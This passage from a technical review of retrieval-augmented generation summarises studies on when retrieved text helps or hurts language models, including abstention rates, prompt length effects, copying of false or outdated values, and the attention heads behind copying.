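The researchers chose 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts and labelled them by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, matched 93% of their labels. The usual shortcut, checking whether the text contains the correct answer as a string, matched only 81%. Many studies of distractors, including the one by Cuconasu and colleagues, rely on that shortcut.

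When the context was insufficient, the models responded as follows:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

On this set, every model abstained more often than it gave a wrong answer, although Joren and colleagues stress that models often answer wrongly when they should abstain. The set includes only 52 questions with insufficient context, so each question accounts for about two percentage points. Wrong answers were more common on larger sets of questions that require combining several facts. Even with sufficient context, the error rates were 14.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.2% for Claude.

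These figures don't show what the models would have done with no context. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's summary of the same study, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without context and 66.1% incorrectly when the context was insufficient. These rates aren't quite comparable, because the first appears to cover all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search failed, and these may be harder.

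Mistral 7B, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers with retrieved text. On one set of multi-step questions, its share of wrong answers fell from 63.6% without context to 59.4% with retrieved text, some of it sufficient to answer the question and some not. On a second set, the share fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Mistral's abstention rate on the first set also fell, from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its share of right answers rose by more, from 6.6% to 28.8%.

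### Why insufficient text sometimes helps

On the larger question sets, the leading models still correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models had already learned the answers in training. Some other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and sometimes the retrieved text supplied one missing link or clarified an ambiguous question.

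*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example of clarification. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't mention Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer to give. Sentences on unrelated topics slightly lowered the model's score for the right word, but this drop didn't appear in the version trained to follow instructions.

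A system that discards all insufficient text will therefore discard some useful text too. But insufficient text can also push a model below its no-memory baseline. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone, where memory limits how much text fits in the prompt. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters answered 14.2% of the Google questions correctly on its own. With retrieved passages cut to their first 16 tokens, it scored between 6.1% and 10.4%, depending on the search method. When the researchers instead compressed each passage into 16 vectors, it scored between 14.4% and 24.7%. The prompt had room for the same number of passages either way, so the loss probably came from what the cut removed. On a set of trivia questions, the model with cut passages scored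 slightly below the baseline with two search methods and above it with one.

### Can a model be told to admit that the answer is missing?

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one batch of Wikipedia pages at a time. They instructed it to explain its reasoning, name the page it used, and reply "Answer not found in the given context" if none of the pages contained the answer. On batches without a relevant page, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Including up to eight worked examples in the prompt, half of them showing the correct refusal, made no significant difference.

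These batches came from above the first relevant page in the search ranking, where Amiraz and colleagues found the most distracting passages. The figure may therefore be higher than for average passages. It may also include some right answers marked as wrong, if a page that nobody had labelled relevant contained the answer.

Fine-tuning didn't reliably solve the problem either. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". Its abstention rate on the multi-step questions fell from 11.8% before training to about 2% afterwards. The other 1,600 examples seem to have trained it to answer nearly every question. A prompt can also cause too much abstention, and the next section describes a case in which a model instructed to answer only from the context abstained on every question.

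### The effect of length

A long prompt could lower accuracy even if nothing in it is misleading. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate this effect from distraction. They used questions from standard tests of maths, general knowledge and programming, and a simple task of summing three variables from a list of fifty. Each prompt contained the information needed to solve the problem, then thousands of tokens of filler, then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information word for word, to check that it could still find it.

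When essays padded the prompts to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays may have been distracting, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell on every task for both small models they tested. In one example, a model had to work out x3, given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, then said it couldn't calculate x3 because it didn't have the value of x2, even though it had just found that value.

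Du and colleagues next blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that it processed the same words as in the short version, but with 30,000 positions between the information and the question. Llama's scores fell by 19.6 to 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral's by 7.9 to 34. They link this to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models worse at handling such distances.

Another version put the blank spaces first and the information directly before the question. This removed the distance between the information and the question, and the drops were smaller, at most 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the models could attend to the spaces. No experiment removed both the filler and the distance, so "length alone" may cover two separate effects. The version with the spaces first is closest to how a memory system works, because retrieved notes usually come before a question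 that the user has typed in one piece, and removing the spaces leaves the no-memory baseline.

Larger models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 1.0 on general knowledge and none on summing variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. The exception was a Claude model, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on general knowledge. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its failures were probably refusals or answers in the wrong format. These models, too, are from 2024 and early 2025.

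Most retrieval prompts are also much shorter than 30,000 tokens. The ten chunks in He and colleagues' set-up came to about 2,000 tokens. At 3,750 tokens, the shortest length Du and colleagues tested with blocked filler, Llama lost 1.7 to 11.3 points. Length is a bigger concern for systems that paste in an entire chat history. It was not the main cause of harm in tests with misleading memories, which a later section covers.

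One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the recitation. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The score also rose without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. The method depends on the model reciting the right information, which is harder when the prompt also contains convincing distractors.

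### When search improves and answers get worse

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also brings in more distractors and a longer prompt. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the number of passages on 500 questions:

| Passages retrieved | Search found the right source | Answer score (word overlap, 0 to 1) |
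|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.426 |

Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the reader, but also mentions truncation as a possible cause, which seems more likely. The reader was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old model, and the software cut off its input at 512 tokens. With five passages the input averaged 470 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so the longest prompts may have lost their question. If overload alone were the cause, a fifth passage should have lowered accuracy, but with the largest chunks, exact-match accuracy rose from 26.0% with four passages to 45.4% with five.

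Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can read far longer prompts. Going from 100 to 200 Wikipedia pages raised the share of Google questions with a relevant page from 82.0% to 87.0%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 56.9%. Accuracy on two other question sets fell by less than a percentage point.

### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding random documents could improve accuracy, which is unexpected if distraction and length both lower it. In their illustration, a model given only the right passage about the Millennium Falcon wrongly answered "Han Solo". When they put passages about a novelist and about Android before that passage, the model correctly answered "Lando Calrissian".

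Over the 10,000 questions, fourteen random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, provided the right passage came directly before the question, but a single random passage lowered it to 48.6%. MPT improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon only got worse. Llama 2's largest gain, from 18.7% to 25.3%, came from adding fifteen random passages to four retrieved by ordinary search. Even strings of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that a model's attention sometimes narrows too far, and that noise prevents this.

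Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results with the original set-up and then examined that set-up. The prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, or NO-RES if the documents didn't contain one. The software cut off every reply after fifteen tokens. It also gave chat models plain text, without the formatting used in their training.

Many of the answers marked wrong were malformed replies. With the right passage alone, Llama 3 scored 14.6%, and 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding twelve random passages made such failures rarer and raised the score to 68.7%, which looked like an improvement in understanding.

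Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens for the reply, and removed the five-token and NO-RES instructions:

| Model | Original prompt: right passage alone / with 14 random | Revised prompt: right passage alone / with 14 random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% / 61.0% | 81.3% / 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% / 67.9% | 87.0% / 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% / 72.4% | 85.7% / 84.4% |
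| Falcon 3 | 71.3% / 68.6% | 85.7% / 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% / 52.3% | 87.1% / 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, no model benefited from fourteen random passages. The only gain from random passages in the study came with a different prompt, which told models to reply "Unsure about answer" when in doubt. With that prompt, random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.4%, still well below the 87.1% it reached with the revised prompt and no random text.

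Adding fourteen random passages lowered these models' accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points, while adding a single highly distracting passage lowered accuracy by at least 5.9 points in the models Amiraz and colleagues tested. The set-ups differ, but both used questions from the same Google collection and mostly models of similar size. How closely a passage resembles the question appears to matter much more than the amount of irrelevant text.

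Cuconasu and colleagues tested on-topic distractors with the same prompt that gave misleading results for random documents, so the drop from 56.4% to 42.8% may be inaccurate too. This problem is less likely to affect Amiraz and colleagues' results, since their models scored about 80% with the right passage alone. Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised prompts only with the right passage next to the question, and didn't repeat the experiment that added random text to ordinary search results. The gain from adding that text, which would matter most in practice, has so far been reproduced only with the faulty prompt.

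## Copying retrieved text over a correct answer

Amiraz and colleagues found that passages tended to reduce accuracy most when they contained a wrong answer the model could repeat. Parroting is repeating a value from the retrieved text regardless of whether it is right for the question. For example, an assistant is parroting if it can name the capital of Australia without retrieved text but answers "Sydney" because the Harbour Street note is in the prompt.

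### Parroting and justified updating

Repeating the retrieved text is often the right thing to do. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are football's world champions. If the prompt contains a report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model should drop its trained answer, because the report is better evidence than the model's own knowledge. This is justified updating. But if the prompt contains "The capital of Poland is London", the model should still answer "Warsaw". Researchers call both cases knowledge conflicts, since the text contradicts what the model learned in training.

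A single answer of "Spain" can't show whether the model weighed the evidence or copied the text, since either would produce it. The difference appears only over many questions. Let p be the chance that the model's own answer is right, and r the chance that the value in the text is right for the question. Switching to the text's value is justified when r is greater than p. A model that weighs the evidence will follow the text less often as p rises or r falls, while a model that copies will follow it at much the same rate.

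### From ignoring the text to repeating it

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, designed the experiment that most later work varies. They took questions that a model answered correctly with a passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type. For "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan. They then measured how often the model kept the original answer:

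memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The readers were T5 models fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. A reader trained on Google questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. On questions similar to the training data, this share rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

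Longpre and colleagues saw ignoring the passage as the fault, and they used "parrot" to mean repeating answers memorized in training, the reverse of its meaning here. They remedied this by adding altered passages to the training data. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unaltered news questions rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. Training on passages that always contained the answer also made the reader models rely on the passage more, so a model can learn to copy if copying always works in its training examples.

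By 2024, researchers were finding the opposite fault. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They asked six models each question without the page, with the correct page, and with altered copies of it. To make the altered copies, they multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or comically.

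| Model | Repeated a wrong value when its own answer was right | Adopted a right value when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Each model adopted correct values more often than wrong ones, so the models weren't copying blindly. However, the two columns cover different questions, and the models were probably less confident in their answers to those in the right-hand column. The test also contains far more wrong pages than a normal document collection, so the left-hand column doesn't show how often users would see such errors.

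### The argument for following the text

A developer might accept these losses. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Retrieved text is on average more reliable than the model's weights.
2. The model can't tell when the text is the less reliable of the two.
3. Therefore the model should always follow the text.

There is good evidence that retrieved text is more reliable than the model's memory when the search works. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the ClashEval questions correctly without a retrieved page and 94.1% when given the correct page. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the accuracy of twenty models fell from 77.9% to 12.0% when the search didn't find enough text, which suggests that the models could supply little of the missing information from memory. Some of that drop may have occurred because those questions were harder.

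The ClashEval figures also give a rough idea of how bad the text would have to be before following it lowered overall accuracy. Suppose a share e of the pages is wrong, and GPT-4o keeps its own right answer in 32.7% of those conflicts, as it did in the test. Its accuracy with retrieval is then about

(1 − e) × 94.1% + e × 46.7% × 32.7%

This stays above 46.7% until e reaches about 60%, so most of the pages would have to be wrong.

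However, the average combines very different results across subjects. With the correct page, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1% on news but only from 62.8% to 92.1% on sports records. The reliability of the passages retrieved for a particular question also matters more than that of the whole collection, and it may be much lower. Even an entirely true note can supply the wrong value. The small models Pandey tested lost accuracy with ordinary retrieval even though the collection was Wikipedia.

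A model's own token probabilities evidently contain some of the information needed to tell when to distrust retrieved text. Wu and colleagues had the model answer with and without the page, then kept the answer with the higher average token probability. On a set of conflicts in which either the page or the model's own answer was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a page nearly always had high probabilities, so the researchers next ranked each answer's probability among answers of the same kind, with or without a page, and compared the ranks. That raised accuracy to 75.4%. It cut errors from following a wrong page by about two-thirds, but errors from ignoring a right page rose fourfold from a low base. The method requires two answers per question and access to the token probabilities.

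If the model has such information, it can do better than always following the text, which is the best of the fixed rules. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On its own, it has a 98% chance of being right on each of 300 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 700. The retrieved text gives the right value for 85% of the questions in each group.

| Rule | Right on the 300 well-known questions | Right on the other 700 | Total |
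|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the text | 294 | 140 | 434 |
| Always follow the text | 255 | 595 | 850 |
| Follow it only on the other 700 | 294 | 595 | 889 |

Always following the retrieved text nearly doubles the number of right answers, from 434 to 850. But among the 300 well-known questions, it makes about 44 right answers wrong and corrects only 5 wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the overall total would probably miss this loss.

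The model could avoid most of these losses by recognizing which questions it can answer reliably on its own. This may be considerably easier than detecting errors in the retrieved text.

### One false sentence and current models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) repeated the conflict test on five newer models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a given film. Before each question, the model read one sentence that confidently stated a false answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer between 94% and 100% of the time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. Llama 4 Maverick gave it 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects and 72.0% for famous ones.

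The models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions on their own, so in many of these cases there was no correct answer to lose. Another version of the test, which comes closer to measuring the loss, quoted the model's own earlier answer in the prompt and then gave the false sentence. On questions the model had answered correctly alone, GPT-5.5 switched to the false value 98.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2%, Claude 93.2%, DeepSeek 77.5% and Llama 56.6%.

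All of these rates except Llama's are higher than GPT-4o's 60.8% on ClashEval, but this doesn't mean newer models are more easily misled, because the tests differ. ClashEval included absurd values and real pages. In the newer test, someone states a fact and immediately asks about it, and a model could reasonably take this as a request to repeat the statement.

Changing the instruction on 100 of the questions supports that reading. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five repeated the false value almost every time. When the prompt instead warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. The commercial models still had access to what they knew. But telling a model to use its own knowledge is another fixed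 rule, and it would lose the correct answers that the model can give only with retrieved text.

Copying also appears to cause errors with genuine documents, not only with the false sentences researchers wrote for these tests. *GT-FENG* (2026) asked eleven models for amounts set by fiscal law. When the software retrieved current versions of the law, 72.8% of the wrong answers were amounts found in the retrieved text. Models given no text also sometimes answered with an amount from another version of the law, so not every match is a copy. The figure also doesn't show how many of these questions the models would have answered correctly without retrieval.

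### What makes a model resist

A model is less likely to copy retrieved text when it is confident in its own answer, but the effect is modest. In ClashEval, when the probability of the model's own answer rose by 10 percentage points, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the value in the retrieved text, depending on the subject. At those rates, going from no confidence to complete certainty would reduce copying by at most 45 points.

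Confidence had a clearer effect in Jeripity Venkata's test when the model's own answer appeared as its previous turn in the conversation. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched answers on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. Claude's rates were similar, while Gemini switched about 95% of the time on both. Jeripity Venkata attributes the extra resistance to the structure of the conversation, but this was also the only version of the prompt that mentioned a disagreement, which may have made the models more careful.

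Models are also less likely to copy implausible values. One ClashEval question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The original page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 without the page. When an altered page gave 45, it answered 45, but when the page gave 300, it went back to 20. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found that when they replaced a number or date with a name, their reader model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. This tendency helps with absurd errors, but a saved note with an old price or the wrong year will usually look plausible.

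Adding other documents to the prompt can make a model less likely to copy a wrong value. When Wu and colleagues added four more, GPT-4o repeated a wrong value over its own right answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. It also followed correct pages slightly less often, 86.8% instead of 90.3%.

The results also depend heavily on details of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using false statements about capitals and five other kinds of fact. Every model was more likely to copy a false claim when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it. Rewording the question changed the rate at which one Qwen model kept its trained answer by up to 95 percentage points. A copying rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a product that uses another. The results also varied with model size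 and training. Larger models generally kept their trained answers more often. Further training after the initial phase made Ministral's instruction-following models 41 percentage points more likely to keep the right capital, but made Qwen models 10 points less likely to.

Resistance to context may also be strongest for facts that change, which are the ones most likely to need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted persuasion better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but most of those questions were about facts that never change, such as who directed a film.

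### When the prompt permits only the context

Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text, so that users can trace each answer to a document. Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* shows what this can cost. The test ran Llama 3.1 8B 147 times in each of three conditions:

| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
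| Three true passages on other subjects | 0% | 100% |

The result in the last row follows from the prompt, which told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. Passages on other subjects are always insufficient, so the prompt required that reply to every question, including those the model could answer without context. The model gave it all 147 times. The same rule explains losses with ordinary retrieval, because whenever the search failed to find the needed information, the model had to abstain even if it could have answered correctly without retrieval.

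When the text lacks the answer, Shen and colleagues' ideal reader answers as if the text were absent. The word "only" in the prompt forbids this. An assistant given this prompt and only the Harbour Street note would have to reply "Not enough information" when asked for the capital of Australia. The 0% therefore measures how the model followed the instruction and doesn't show that the passages confused it. The same rule explains Jeripity Venkata's result, since models that may use only the document will repeat a false value if the document contains one.

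Fasolino's test was small. It used one 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits, and 37 distinct questions, some of which appeared more than once. The gap between 83.7% and 77.6% is nine answers out of 147, or three questions at three runs each, too few to establish that retrieval lowers accuracy in general. The questions also concerned well-known subjects, where a model is most likely to be right without retrieval, so retrieval can do the most harm. The drop to 0%, however, is much too large to be chance.

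Only the run without context had an instruction that let the model use its own knowledge. No run paired that instruction with irrelevant passages, so the test can't separate the effect of the passages from that of the instruction. Permission may not be enough for a small model, since Pandey's permissive prompt gained only half a point.

### The attention heads that copy

Research on the internal workings of language models has identified some of the parts that do the copying. An attention head is a small component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a copying circuit made of two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token information about the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses this to find an earlier place where the current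 token occurred, and makes whatever followed it there more likely to come next:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If "Poland is London" appears in the prompt and the answer begins "The capital of Poland is", this mechanism makes "London" more likely to come next, whether or not the earlier statement is true.

Later work found retrieval heads, which copy from long prompts and make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). The heads that *HeadMem* (2026) identified in Llama and Mistral behaved much like induction heads, matching words in the question to the same words in the context. Masking 16 of them lowered Llama's score on a small long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4. This matching could explain why models so easily copy a wrong value from a passage on the right subject, since the heads would match the subject and copy whatever value came with it.

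Copying doesn't seem to erase the trained answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*) disabled the 50 attention heads that contributed most to answers drawn from the context. The model's score on a reading test fell from 0.401 to zero, but the model could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic as well as before. Disabling 50 random heads had little effect on reading. Reading from the prompt and recalling from the weights must therefore rely on at least partly separate components.

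In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave a model with 1.4 billion parameters false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". They found one attention head that favoured the answer learned in training and another that favoured the city in the prompt. Reversing the effect of the first head made the model repeat the false city 88% of the time. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found groups of such heads in the later layers and located the conflict where their outputs merge. Removing selected heads raised the average rate at which eight models gave the trained answer from 49.7% to 93.7%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also found that changing the strength of certain heads shifts a model between trained and copied answers.

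The division of labour between heads is less clear than these results suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examined the four heads that most affected copying from a single false sentence. Two of them had the opposite effect when a coherent paragraph made the same false claim. Disabling the three heads whose removal helped most raised the probability of the trained answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but disabling ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing a fixed set of heads is therefore unlikely to prevent this copying in general.

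Copying also seems easier to switch on than off. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) compared a model's internal activity on sentences that falsely answered a question with its activity on unrelated sentences that mentioned the same false value. They then added or subtracted the difference as the model ran. A small change at any of several points in the prompt could make the model copy a value it would otherwise have ignored. Restoring the trained answer took a change ten times as large, worked only at the false value itself, and sometimes made the output less fluent. At best, it recovered the right answer on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of one set of questions in two models with 2 billion parameters, and on a quarter in a model half that size. Yu and colleagues had also found the trained answer harder to promote than the copied one. Neither team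 tested a model with more than 3 billion parameters, and larger models tend to keep their trained answers more often, so the imbalance may be smaller in the models people use today.

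## Stale and mis-dated facts

In the studies covered in the last section, researchers planted most of the false values. In a real store, much of the wrong text was true when someone wrote it. A stale fact is one that a newer fact has replaced, such as a saved address after the user has moved. A mis-dated fact has the wrong time attached, either in the store or in the model's reading of it. A wrong date can make a stale fact look current.

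### Three dates for one fact

An address is true for a period called its validity interval, or valid time in database design. The date a memory system saves the address is its storage time, which may be later than the date someone stated it. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, uses both times to define the right answer to a question as the value that held at the time the question is about, based only on what the system had recorded when the question arrived.

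The move from Sydney to Melbourne might look like this:

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The user fills in a form that gives 14 Harbour Street, Sydney |
| 16 May | The user moves to Melbourne |
| 10 June | The user tells the assistant, "I moved to Melbourne last month" |
| 2 July | The memory system processes the June chat and saves a note |
| 5 October | The user uploads the February form, and the system reads it |

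On 6 October the user asks when they moved and where they live. The right answers are "in May" and "Melbourne". Confusing the dates produces several wrong ones:

| What the system does | Wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Takes the date of the remark for the date of the move | "You moved on 10 June" |
| Counts "last month" back from the day it saved the note | "You moved in June" |
| Counts "last month" back from the day of the question | "You moved in September" |
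| Takes the day it read the form for a day on which the address was true | "You live at 14 Harbour Street" |

Without memory, the assistant couldn't have answered either question, so it gave wrong answers where it would otherwise have abstained. Memory can replace a correct answer with a wrong one only if the model already knows the current value, which is possible for public facts such as laws and medical guidance.

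### Outdated documents against right answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, directly measured how much accuracy models lose when they retrieve outdated documents. They collected 317 reversals, which are questions whose official answer has changed, with dated sources for the old and new answers. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. The legal reversals include the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. In medicine, guidelines once recommended routine beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

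The researchers first asked each question without a document, then added a single line giving a year and the old recommendation. Their poisoning rate is the rate of lost answers, L / K, with that line as the retrieved text.

Twelve models answered the medical questions without documents, to test whether recent changes were harder than old ones. Eleven of the twelve answered at least 94% of the questions about long-settled changes correctly. On the 87 recent changes, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The recent questions may also be harder for other reasons, but the models clearly had gaps in knowledge that retrieval could fill and many correct answers that it could make wrong.

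With a neutral label and no instruction about the document, the outdated line made 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers wrong, and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Adding an instruction to follow the document when it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

Other fields showed smaller effects. In this table the medical figures for Qwen differ slightly from those above because the set of questions differs by one:

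| Field | Llama 3.1 8B: neutral / told to follow | Qwen2.5 7B: neutral / told to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30% / 66% | 36% / 76% |
| Law | 17% / 20% | 44% / 62% |
| Software | 16% / 29% | 29% / 35% |
| Platform policy | 15% / 42% | 41% / 54% |

The neutral figures are the better guide to ordinary retrieval. In the other condition, the prompt told the model to follow the document and falsely described it as the "most current" documentation, so a model that followed it was doing what the developer asked. The "most current" label alone raised Qwen's rate in medicine from 37% to 61%, though it made little difference to Llama.

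GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the field, but an outdated document flipped 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues appear to have used the stronger prompt here too, so the 89% loss in medicine shows how far a capable model will go along with a stale document when told to, but not how often it would do so under a neutral prompt.

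A larger model didn't reliably help. Under the stronger prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost a larger share of its correct medical answers (91%) than the 8-billion-parameter version did, but a smaller share of its correct software answers (17%).

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current document instead, six open models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 (64%) correctly with no document and 99% with the current one. With the outdated document, it kept 19 of its 56 right answers, which is 22% of the 87 questions. If the outdated documents corrected none of its wrong answers, following the documents was more accurate than answering alone as long as fewer than about 45% of them were outdated. The questions all concern recent changes, so a general question set would give a different threshold.

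A model that can label a document as outdated may still follow it. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 old recommendations as superseded. But it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so it was hardly recognizing the reversals. For 53 medical questions that it had answered correctly without a document, the model had labelled every old recommendation as superseded. It still got 35 of them wrong when told to follow the document.

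### The same document on two dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model takes account of time, using 50 cases in which guidance was reversed and the old guidance had a documented end date. They kept the document, the question and the answer options identical, and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, from one when the old guidance was still valid to one when it had expired. They used the same document on both dates because outdated and current documents contain different recommendations, so comparing them can't show whether the model takes account of time.

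The score is how much more often the model gave the old answer while it was valid than after it had expired. A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores zero.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in prose | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

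Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the large models can apply a validity rule but don't infer one from ordinary dates. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the dates-only prompt omits when the guidance changed. A reader who sees advice from 2019 and a question from 2024 can't tell whether the advice has expired without knowing about the reversal. The low scores may therefore partly reflect missing information, but either way a publication date is a poor substitute for an end date.

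The researchers also traced how the question's date affected the answer inside the two large models. They ran each question twice, first with a date on which the document was valid and then with a later date. During the second run, they replaced the model's internal state at the tokens of the question's date with the state from the first run. This moved the answer back towards the old recommendation by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama (a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible word before it turns scores into probabilities). Copying the state around the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, moved the answer by less than 0.05 logits.

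That result is largely expected, since copying the state at the lowest layer is almost the same as retyping the date. The later steps are more informative. By layer 39 in Llama, 75% of the effect had reached the point where the model produces its answer, and by layer 63 in Qwen, 80% had. Attention accounted for most of the early transfer. The attention heads involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number passed a threshold. The models seem to handle an explicit end date with the same mechanism they use for other comparisons, which may be why stating one works so well. The researchers used at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already responded to the date, so the finding may not extend to cases where it doesn't.

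### Old and new values in the same prompt

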